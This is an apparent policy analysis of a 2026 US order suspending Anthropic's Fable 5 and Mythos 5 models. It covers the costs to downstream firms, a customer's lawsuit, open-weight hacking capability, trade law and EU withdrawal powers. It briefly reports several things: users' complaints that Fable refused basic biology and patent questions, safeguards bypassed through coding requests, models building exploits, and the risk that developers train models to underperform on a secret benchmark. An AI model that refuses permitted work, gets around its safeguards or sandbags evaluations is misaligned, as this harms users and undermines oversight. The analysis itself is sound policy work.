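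The formula also counts a small chance of disaster the same as a certain loss of the same average size, but most people don't see them as equal. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between losing $20 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, at $19.80, but most people prefer the certain loss, just as they buy insurance. The public might therefore reasonably want a ban when the chance of harm is a little below the break-even point. However, C should include losses that are hard to put a price on, such as the damage that an arbitrary order does to trust in the law.

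The formula also does not show who bears the losses. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and would pay the whole $1 billion cost of withdrawing its model. If the model caused $100 billion in losses to the public, the developer could lose at most its $10 billion. If withdrawal halves the risk, it benefits the public when the chance of harm is above 2%, but it benefits the developer financially only when that chance is above 20%. Between those figures, a developer that cares only about money will keep selling a model that the public would be better off without. This is the best economic reason not to leave the decision to the developer.

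Officials have the opposite problem. The public will blame them if they leave a model available and a disaster follows, but customers bear most of the losses from an unnecessary ban, and foreign customers cannot vote against the officials who imposed it. A government could partly correct this by compensating customers when a ban turns out to have been a mistake. Officials would then have to take those losses more seriously, though the prospect of a large bill might also make them hesitate in a real emergency.

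## What does a ban cost businesses that build on the model?

If a government bans an AI model, downstream businesses (firms that build their products or their work on another company's model) lose income and have to pay for a replacement. Under American law, they will rarely get the money back. The June directive probably did these businesses limited damage, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of their total losses. A similar order against a model that firms had relied on for a year would cost them far more.

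### What happened to Fable's users

Software that uses a model sends requests over the internet, and each request specifies which model to use. On 12 June, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable about once a minute. The 36th attempt got a reply, but the 37th, at 9:59 pm Eastern Time, got an error message from Anthropic telling him to use Opus 4.8 instead.

Someone using a chat window could pick another model, but an automated program would fail unless its developers had already programmed it to switch, and a long task might stop halfway through. Anthropic kept all its other models running, so most users had a substitute. Some resellers automatically switched their customers' workflows to Opus. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, these workflows stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable returned, until the customer switched them back.

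Opus 4.8 was the weaker model, so switching to it could lower the quality of a firm's product. A careful firm also has to test its product again after a switch, because two models given the same instructions may format their answers differently, refuse different requests and make different mistakes. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* advised firms not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback. It recommended deciding task by task which work could move to another model, and pausing any work for which worse answers or different safety behaviour would be unacceptable. Gartner expected tasks that needed a frontier model's abilities to go back to human staff.

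Firms that returned to Fable in July had reason to test it again, because Anthropic had added a stricter classifier. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days users were complaining about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe had seen Fable refuse bland patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products, and thought it was even more restrictive after its return. Users' complaints are weak evidence of how much worse the model had become, but they suggest that some of the harm to businesses outlasted the ban.

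There is better evidence that the immediate losses were small. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that most large companies had not yet built Fable into their products in any meaningful way and were unlikely to suffer substantial harm. Gartner also thought the immediate impact was limited. Both firms sell advice on this sort of risk and would gain from exaggerating it, which makes their judgement more credible. But Forrester was writing while the models were still offline and could not know how long the ban would last.

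Fable's price also limited how many firms depended on it. Steptoe's columnist noted that it cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The columnist thought it very unlikely that the main legal software products ran on Fable. However, at least one legal start-up did use it, and that company sued the government.

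### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, California, sells software that writes pleadings and motions within minutes from the case documents a lawyer uploads, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Its developers include Canadian nationals who work from Canada. The June directive covered these Canadians directly, whereas Legion's American staff lost Fable only as a side effect.

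Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* lists Lutnick among the defendants. Anthropic was not a party, but when asked about the case, it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called integral to building and running its platform. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of going beyond what three laws allow: the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. The claim under the Export Control Reform Act looked the most promising because the government had a weak case that using a model online is an export. The claim under the Administrative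 Procedure Act faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted export controls from most of that act.

Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and to stop the government from enforcing it in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim for money.

Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Lawyers have a reason to choose such strong words, because a judge will freeze a government order at the start of a case only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held that a financial loss the plaintiff could later recover meets this test only if it threatens the survival of the business. Some judges are more lenient when the plaintiff could never recover the money, as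 is usually the case in suits against the government.

Losing Fable is unlikely to have threatened Legion's survival. The company had used the model for three days at most, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Its competitors lost Fable at the same time, and Legion could use any other model they switched to. This weakens Legion's argument that AI moves so fast that a firm can never catch up after a suspension. Legion might have suffered more if Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as Lutnick wrote it, because Legion's Canadian developers would have lost Fable while a rival with an all-American staff kept it.

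Anthropic restored Fable eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published on 31 July 2026 by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, links the dismissal to the return of access. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

A judge also never decided whether the case had become moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to resolve. The government would surely have argued that it had, because Legion had asked for an end to the order and the order had ended. In an unrelated lawsuit over a government fund, the US Department of Justice (2026) cited a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that a case is moot once the challengers have received "the precise relief" they requested.

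Lower courts have dismissed similar cases. In *Eden, LLC v. Jim Justice*, Judge Pamela Harris (2022) wrote for a federal appeals court that a challenge to West Virginia's pandemic restrictions was moot because the governor had ended them and there was no reasonable chance he would bring them back. The law firm Schwabe describes a later case about race- and sex-based presumptions in a federal transport programme. Both the plaintiffs and the government wanted to continue, but the judge dismissed the case because a new rule had already removed the presumptions.

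Legion could have replied by citing the voluntary cessation exception, the rule that a defendant should not escape a ruling by stopping for a while and then starting again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because this declaration did not show that the government would refrain from doing the same thing to him again.

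Lutnick lifted the June directive without giving up any of the authority he had claimed, so Legion had a reasonable argument that its case was not moot. But it would have had to show a real risk that the government would cut off Legion itself again, and winning would have brought a ruling but no money, so a small company had little commercial reason to keep paying lawyers.

### Why customers rarely get compensation

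The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A contract can be property, but in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) the Supreme Court rejected a compensation claim from a customer that had lost the benefit of its contract.

Omnia held a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at less than the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire production of steel plate for a year and ordered it not to supply Omnia. Omnia lost a large expected profit and asked for compensation. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, which had only become impossible to perform. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things", it wrote. When lawful state action frustrates a contract in this way, the customer bears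 the loss.

A Fable customer's claim would be weaker than Omnia's, because the government did not take the model. Anthropic kept it and was free to sell it again 18 days later. Courts sometimes treat a regulation as a taking, but they consider how much value it destroyed and what the owner could reasonably have expected. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A customer who lost one of several available models for 18 days would have little chance of winning.

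The rule is harsh on the individual firm, but a government could hardly regulate without it. Almost any tariff, embargo or safety recall ruins somebody's contract, and the government would have to pay compensation for every one.

If a court found the June directive unlawful, a customer could get it cancelled but would probably receive no money for the weeks it lasted. *Omnia* might not prevent compensation, since it concerns lawful action, but other rules probably would. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue the federal government for "relief other than money damages", and the Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for money but excludes those for interference with contract rights.

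A lawsuit against Anthropic would also have been unlikely to succeed, because contract law usually excuses a supplier if a government order forbids it to perform. Many contracts repeat this in a force majeure clause, which covers events outside the parties' control. Gartner warned that most business agreements were not written with a sudden government suspension in mind, and advised firms to check what theirs provide.

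The downstream business may not have the same excuse with its own customers, because the June directive did not forbid work such as drafting legal motions. If a firm had promised its clients a certain speed or quality and could deliver it without Fable only at greater expense, a court would probably hold it to the promise. The firm can then be liable to its clients and unable to recover its losses from its supplier.

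### What is a standby model worth?

Since firms can't count on compensation, they have to protect themselves. A hypothetical firm earns $20,000 a day from a feature that runs on a frontier model, and the government bans the model for 18 days. The firm moves the feature to a weaker model and keeps 80% of the income, so it loses $4,000 a day, or $72,000 over the ban. Moving and retesting the feature costs another $10,000, for a total loss of $82,000.

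The firm could have paid $15,000 a year to keep a second model connected and tested, ready to take over without any loss. Because this backup would save $82,000 in a ban like this one, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of such a ban is more than about 18% ($15,000 ÷ $82,000), or roughly one ban every five and a half years.

| Change to the example | Loss the standby prevents | Yearly chance of a ban that justifies it |
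| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $82,000 | 18% |
| The standby keeps only 95% of the income | $64,000 | 23% |
| The ban lasts 60 days | $250,000 | 6% |
| Without a standby, the feature earns nothing for 18 days | $360,000 | 4% |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a ban from a single American case. But a standby also helps when a developer has a technical failure or raises its prices. If those benefits are worth $5,000 a year to the firm, the chance of a ban only has to exceed about 12% for the standby to be worth its cost.

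For a small firm whose feature earned $500 a day, the same ban would cost $1,800 in income and $10,000 in migration. The standby would cost more than that, so the firm would lose money by buying it even if it knew a ban was coming. Diversifying is much cheaper, relative to income, for a large company.

Much of the advice that firms received in June was about making it easier to switch models. Forrester recommends software that can redirect requests to another developer's model, fallback models tested in advance, and a list of every workflow that depends on one particular model. It also recommends asking suppliers which models their products use, because a firm may depend on a banned model without knowing it. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, also suggests spreading work across several models in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, but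 concedes that this may be costly and inefficient.

The choice of backup model matters too. Opus 4.8 worked as a backup in June because Lutnick's letter named only two models, but an order against all of Anthropic's models would have removed it as well. A model from a second American developer is safer but still carries some risk, since the White House held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same month. Forrester advises against switching to a foreign supplier, because a business would then depend on a different government, but it recommends considering foreign models, and models a business can run on its own machines, as backups.

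Lawyers also told companies to find out who uses the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Forrester points out that Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans if it had held citizenship details for its users and its customers had also been able to enforce the restriction. Legion's Canadian developers would still have lost access. Such controls would make the next shutdown smaller, but every business customer would have to decide who may collect and see its staff's citizenship details.

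### How far do these losses count against a ban?

Firms may also react to the risk of a ban before one happens. In August, five Democratic senators warned in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that customers may avoid building American models into critical work if access can end at any time without notice. They said developers might delay releases or move resources away from frontier models. The reasoning is sound, because a firm that spends money fitting its product to one model loses much of that investment if it loses access to the model. But the senators offered no measurements, and a fall in investment would be hard to attribute to one order.

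Short, rare bans should not deter much investment. The firm in the example earns $7.3 million a year from its feature. Even with an 18% chance each year of an 18-day ban, its expected loss is about $15,000 a year, or 0.2% of that income. A ban of unknown length is more worrying. When Legion sued, 11 days after the order, it could not tell whether Fable would return the next week or never. Officials could have reduced that uncertainty with little effort by publishing what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

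A serious cyberattack would also cost businesses money. Maersk, the shipping company, estimated that the NotPetya malware of 2017 cost it up to $300 million. An 18-day ban would have to affect nearly 3,700 firms like the one in the example to cause losses that large. This comparison does not justify a ban by itself, because the losses from a ban are certain while an attack is only possible. But a government protecting networks may also be protecting downstream businesses, including some that complain about the order.

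Adding up firms' losses would also misstate the loss to society. If a law firm stops paying Legion and buys a rival's software, Legion's loss is partly the rival's gain. Other losses never appear in a company's accounts. The Next Web noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had been testing the models and lost access to them, so the order interrupted the kind of work that could have shown how dangerous they were.

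In court papers, Legion described its industry as "defined by continuous access to the most capable models". If that were enough to defeat an order, it would defeat every ban, including one on a model that was helping criminals shut down hospitals. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer later made a much stronger objection, that an agency had cut companies off "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A government could meet that objection and still keep the power to stop a dangerous model. The five senators took a similar position. They supported action against real threats, and asked what notice companies would get, how they could submit technical evidence and whether they could appeal.

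Advance notice can save a customer a lot of money. If two weeks' warning let the firm in the example adjust the substitute and keep 95% of its income instead of 80%, the ban would cost it $28,000 instead of $82,000. But attackers would get the same two weeks, so a transition period, like a deadline to repair, suits a narrow jailbreak much better than a universal one. Even then, officials could ask the developer to stop accepting new users and to block hacking requests more strictly while existing customers prepare to move.

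A narrower order would have spared many customers, but perhaps not Legion. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards by asking it to fix code, so officials could have asked Anthropic to send all coding requests to Opus 4.8 and leave Fable available for everything else. A lawyer drafting a motion would have noticed no difference, but Legion's engineers, who used Fable to develop their software, would still have lost it for much of their work.

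## What can one country's ban achieve on its own?

A country that bans a model stops attackers only until they find another one that is about as good. The share of the risk that the ban removes, e in the break-even formula, therefore depends on whether rival companies already offer the same dangerous ability and how soon an open-weight model will have it. It also depends on whether the country controls the developer or only its own market.

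The June directive covered two models from one company. When Lutnick signed it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on public sale and had done about as well as Mythos Preview on the hardest individual hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI is American, so the US government could have tried to restrict GPT-5.5 with a second directive. It had no such power over the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which publish the weights of their best models.

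### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes better weights. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and developers may have had private models this good much earlier.

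The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, roughly matching Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Anyone can now download Ergo, or a Chinese model that scores higher than Fable 5 on this index.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimated in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

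In July, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the older GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on a set of 70 short hacking tasks. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model may stall on a long attack through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

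An average gap is a poor guide to when a particular ability will spread. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. Kimi K3's successor did far better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that it did about as well as one of the two models that the June directive covered.

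*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and nobody was defending the network. Neither model got through Zero Energy, a harder network that OpenAI's Astra models had beaten. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

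Moonshot published those weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. If the United States had banned Mythos 5 permanently in June, the ban would have kept this level of hacking ability from the public for about five months at most.

### What a few months are worth

One country's ban cannot keep a hacking ability from attackers for good. In that sense, the security newsletter Risky Business News was right to headline its analysis "Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot". But a delay can prevent some attacks permanently, because a hacking model becomes less useful to attackers as defenders repair the flaws it can find. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

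Suppose a new model would let attackers do $100 million of damage in the first month after its release. Defenders who have the model repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, so the damage falls by a tenth each month and totals about $920 million over two years. An equally capable open-weight model will appear after five months.

| Who has the model for the first five months | Damage over two years | Share prevented |
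| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | $920 million | – |
| Only defenders | $511 million | 45% |
| Nobody | $865 million | 6% |

When only defenders have the model, attackers can't use it during the five months when the most flaws are open. Under a total ban, defenders repair nothing in the meantime, so most of the damage happens later. Real defenders have other tools, so a total ban would prevent somewhat more than 6% of the damage. Substitutes reduce the benefit of vetted access too. If half of the attackers could switch immediately to a rival's model, vetted access would prevent about 22% of the damage instead of 45%.

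For its first two weeks, the June directive resembled the bottom row. Lutnick's letter of 26 June brought it closer to the middle row, but only for the American organisations on his list.

The best real example of a useful delay is one that a developer chose itself. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report that the limited release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. GLM-5.3 then arrived with safeguards that simple techniques bypassed between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its caution worked. The flaws also had to be repaired after they were found, and open-source projects had a large backlog of unpatched bugs.

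A published security fix can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page. Defenders are therefore much better off if their fixes reach users before attackers can download a model like this, which makes the early months especially valuable.

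### Home states and customer states

The United States could cut off users in every country because Anthropic is an American company that keeps its weights on servers it controls. But people can get around even a home country's order if the developer keeps serving some customers. The R Street Institute points out that a foreigner can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and that an American can pass on the model's answers. These workarounds did not matter in June because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the ban to allow it to collect citizenship data. If it can identify foreigners, a similar order in future could leave Americans connected, and officials would face fewer complaints from their own voters.

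A country where a developer has customers but is not based can stop it from serving people there, but users elsewhere keep the model. Italy's data-protection authority did this to ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

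Banning a model developed in another country makes sense when the model endangers its own users, for example by mishandling their data, which was Italy's concern. Such a ban is a poor defence against hacking, because a criminal abroad could still use the model to attack an Italian hospital, while the hospital's security staff could no longer use it. A large market such as the European Union has more influence, since a developer may change its model everywhere to avoid losing those customers.

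The developer's home state can also forbid it to publish a model's weights, which a customer state cannot do.

### Reactions abroad

The European Commission responded within two days. According to Euronews (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the risks from such models "a shared challenge, not one confined to a single jurisdiction or company" and said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

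Regnier also said the episode showed why Europe needs more "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. According to The Decoder, European experts agreed that the episode was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do. Europe's AI companies have fallen behind, and the continent lacks large data centres and the power stations to run them. A European model a year behind the most advanced ones would protect its users from an American order, but it might be of little use against attackers with better tools.

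Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier in June. In *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, Rieger (2026) reports that Canadians drew two lessons from the ban: that middle powers should secure guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, and that relying on American technology is risky. Guaranteed access would be much cheaper than building a rival model, but it would have to come from the US government, because a promise from Anthropic would offer little protection if that government ordered the company to cut off access. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the ban a "massive wake-up call", though he had a commercial reason to say so because Cohere sells an alternative to American models.

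In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy, in India, looks beyond the ban to the US president's executive order of 2 June. Under the order, the US government helps choose which "trusted partners" get a new model early and judges models against a classified benchmark. Reddy argues that developers will find it hard to refuse this "voluntary" system, and that it leaves other countries unsure who will get access to frontier models. This gives India a reason to want its own models, though Reddy does not say how it should get them or what they would cost.

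None of these statements included a budget, and most date from the ban's first three days, when nobody knew how long it would last. Two days after the order, EU regulators had not decided whether they needed new guidance or policy, according to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026).

There is even less evidence that customers changed suppliers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. But Fable had been back for more than two weeks by then, and a strong new model attracts customers even without a ban. To link the demand to the ban, one would need to know how many of the subscribers had left an American supplier, and why.

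### Do bans push customers towards Chinese models?

The economist Tyler Cowen has predicted that such bans would send some countries to China or to open-weight models. This is plausible because the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are also cheap. AISI paid about $6 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks that both models always solved.

A customer that fears another shutdown needs model weights it can keep, which don't have to be Chinese. Ergo, an open-weight model from an American company, is about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi.

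On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which is what the June directive cut off. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

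If Beijing used these rules to hold back the weights of its best hacking models, American bans would work for longer. But the easier terms for open-source exports suggest that Beijing mostly wants Chinese companies to keep publishing their models.

The case for denying a model to adversaries depends on the same gap of several months. A foreign intelligence service that gets Mythos 5 in June instead of an equivalent in November has five more months to break into systems that their owners have not fixed. Cutting off access may also widen the gap if Chinese laboratories rely on distilling American models.

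Both arguments justify keeping the model from Russian spies and Chinese laboratories, but not from a Canadian hospital. Customers like the hospital may switch to a rival developer. Their money would then help pay for the rival's next model, and the model they switch to might have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

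An 18-day ban probably led few customers to switch to other providers. Repeated or open-ended bans on all foreigners would lead more to switch, while identity checks and limits on mass querying could deny adversaries almost as much. Those checks would miss some spies posing as ordinary customers, so the argument for a wider ban is stronger when even brief access by one spy could do great harm.

### What trade law allows

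The Commission's complaint about discrimination would be hard to win as a claim under trade law. The World Trade Organization has separate agreements for goods and services, and its members have never settled which one covers software that people use or download over the internet. The goods agreement prohibits most export restrictions and requires governments to treat destinations equally. The services agreement mainly protects foreign sellers, so it gives foreign customers little help when a government stops its own company from serving them.

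Both agreements also have security exceptions. A government may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as supplying armed forces or an "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled for the first time that it could review whether such an emergency existed, and found that Russia's conflict with Ukraine was one. In 2022 another panel rejected this defence for American steel and aluminium tariffs because the tensions behind them were not serious enough. The United States denies that any panel may review its security decisions. It appealed the 2022 ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling has no legal force.

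The United States could plausibly invoke an emergency to keep a hacking model from Russian intelligence, but it would struggle to show that an emergency existed with Canada. In practice, nobody could make the United States obey a ruling against it.

A country that bans a foreign model faces stricter trade rules than one that bans a domestic model, because it is shutting out a foreign seller. In 2005 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled on Antigua's challenge to an American ban on internet gambling. It accepted that the ban protected public morals, but ruled against the United States because American law appeared to let domestic companies, but not foreign ones, take online bets on horse races. A government that bans a foreign AI model as dangerous should therefore expect to have to ban any equally dangerous domestic model.

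### The Manchester Compact

Several home states could achieve more by acting together than one could alone. If the United States and China both held back models above a certain level of hacking ability, attackers would have far fewer substitutes. Britain proposed a first step on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

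The G20 is a sensible place to try, since its members include the home states of Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai, as well as Canada, India and the European Union, whose officials or commentators objected in June. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Britain's four subjects do not include a joint power to stop a model. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

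Shared disclosure and independent checks could still make a later joint ban easier. In June, foreign governments had to rely on Washington's claim that Fable was dangerous. If they had seen the same test results, some might have restricted similar models themselves, and others might have found evidence that the order was a mistake.

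## Which laws let a government stop a model, and on what conditions?

The European Union has a law designed for taking a general-purpose AI model off the market, and its powers took effect in August 2026. The United States has no such law. Lutnick therefore used export controls in June, and the White House has since relied on reviews it calls voluntary. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would let officials stop a dangerous model under stated conditions, but none had taken effect by the November 2026 elections.

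A developer's warning would have a different effect under each of these laws. In the EU, it can start an investigation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed American bill, it could be nearly enough by itself for the government to suspend a model for up to 45 days.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

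Articles 92 and 93 set out what the Commission can do if it doubts that the developer has done enough. Under the act's timetable, they began to apply on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the June directive. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and did not affect these two articles.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the rules. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model and its source code, and appoint outside experts. This gives EU officials a legal way to check the claims in an alarming system card.

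Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The request is therefore in effect an order, unlike the White House's request to OpenAI in June, which carried no legal penalty.

It is less clear how much evidence the Commission needs to order a model's withdrawal. It can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal does not repeat this phrase and explicitly requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". It would be odd if the harsher measure needed less evidence, and the EU courts' proportionality test would probably prevent that. But a developer fighting a withdrawal would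 have to rely on the courts to apply that test, because the article sets no clear standard of evidence.

A warning about a model without its safeguards could reasonably lead the Commission to evaluate it. The warning would be much weaker grounds for withdrawal, because a concern about the public version can't be substantiated without testing the safeguards too. The Commission normally gives the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

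### Italy's bans on other grounds

Italy's data-protection authority has acted against two AI services without deciding whether either model could help someone attack a network or make a weapon. In one case, on 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, did not tell people how it used their data, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

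In April the authority published a list of changes OpenAI had to make. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on 28 April. Lutnick published no such list in June.

In January 2025 the authority asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek how they used data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this answer completely inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had already published its model's weights, so Italians could still run the model on their own machines without sending data to China. The order could still serve its privacy purpose, although a similar order could not keep a hacking tool from criminals once its weights were public.

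Under data-protection law, a developer's statements about data matter a great deal, and DeepSeek's reply was one reason for the order. A developer's claim that its model is good at hacking is irrelevant under this law.

### America's voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a week before Anthropic released Fable. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The benchmark tests only hacking, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help make a biological weapon would not qualify.

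The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days, although press reports usually describe the period as a review before public release. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

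Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so Lutnick could require an export licence ten days later without formally contradicting the president. Developers also could not have enforced the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights against the government.

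On 4 August the administration reviewed a draft of the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

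Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. But they could publish the procedure, including who decides, how long they may take and how a company can object, without helping anyone cheat. Secrecy may also favour the companies that attend the meetings. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

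### Is it licensing by another name?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

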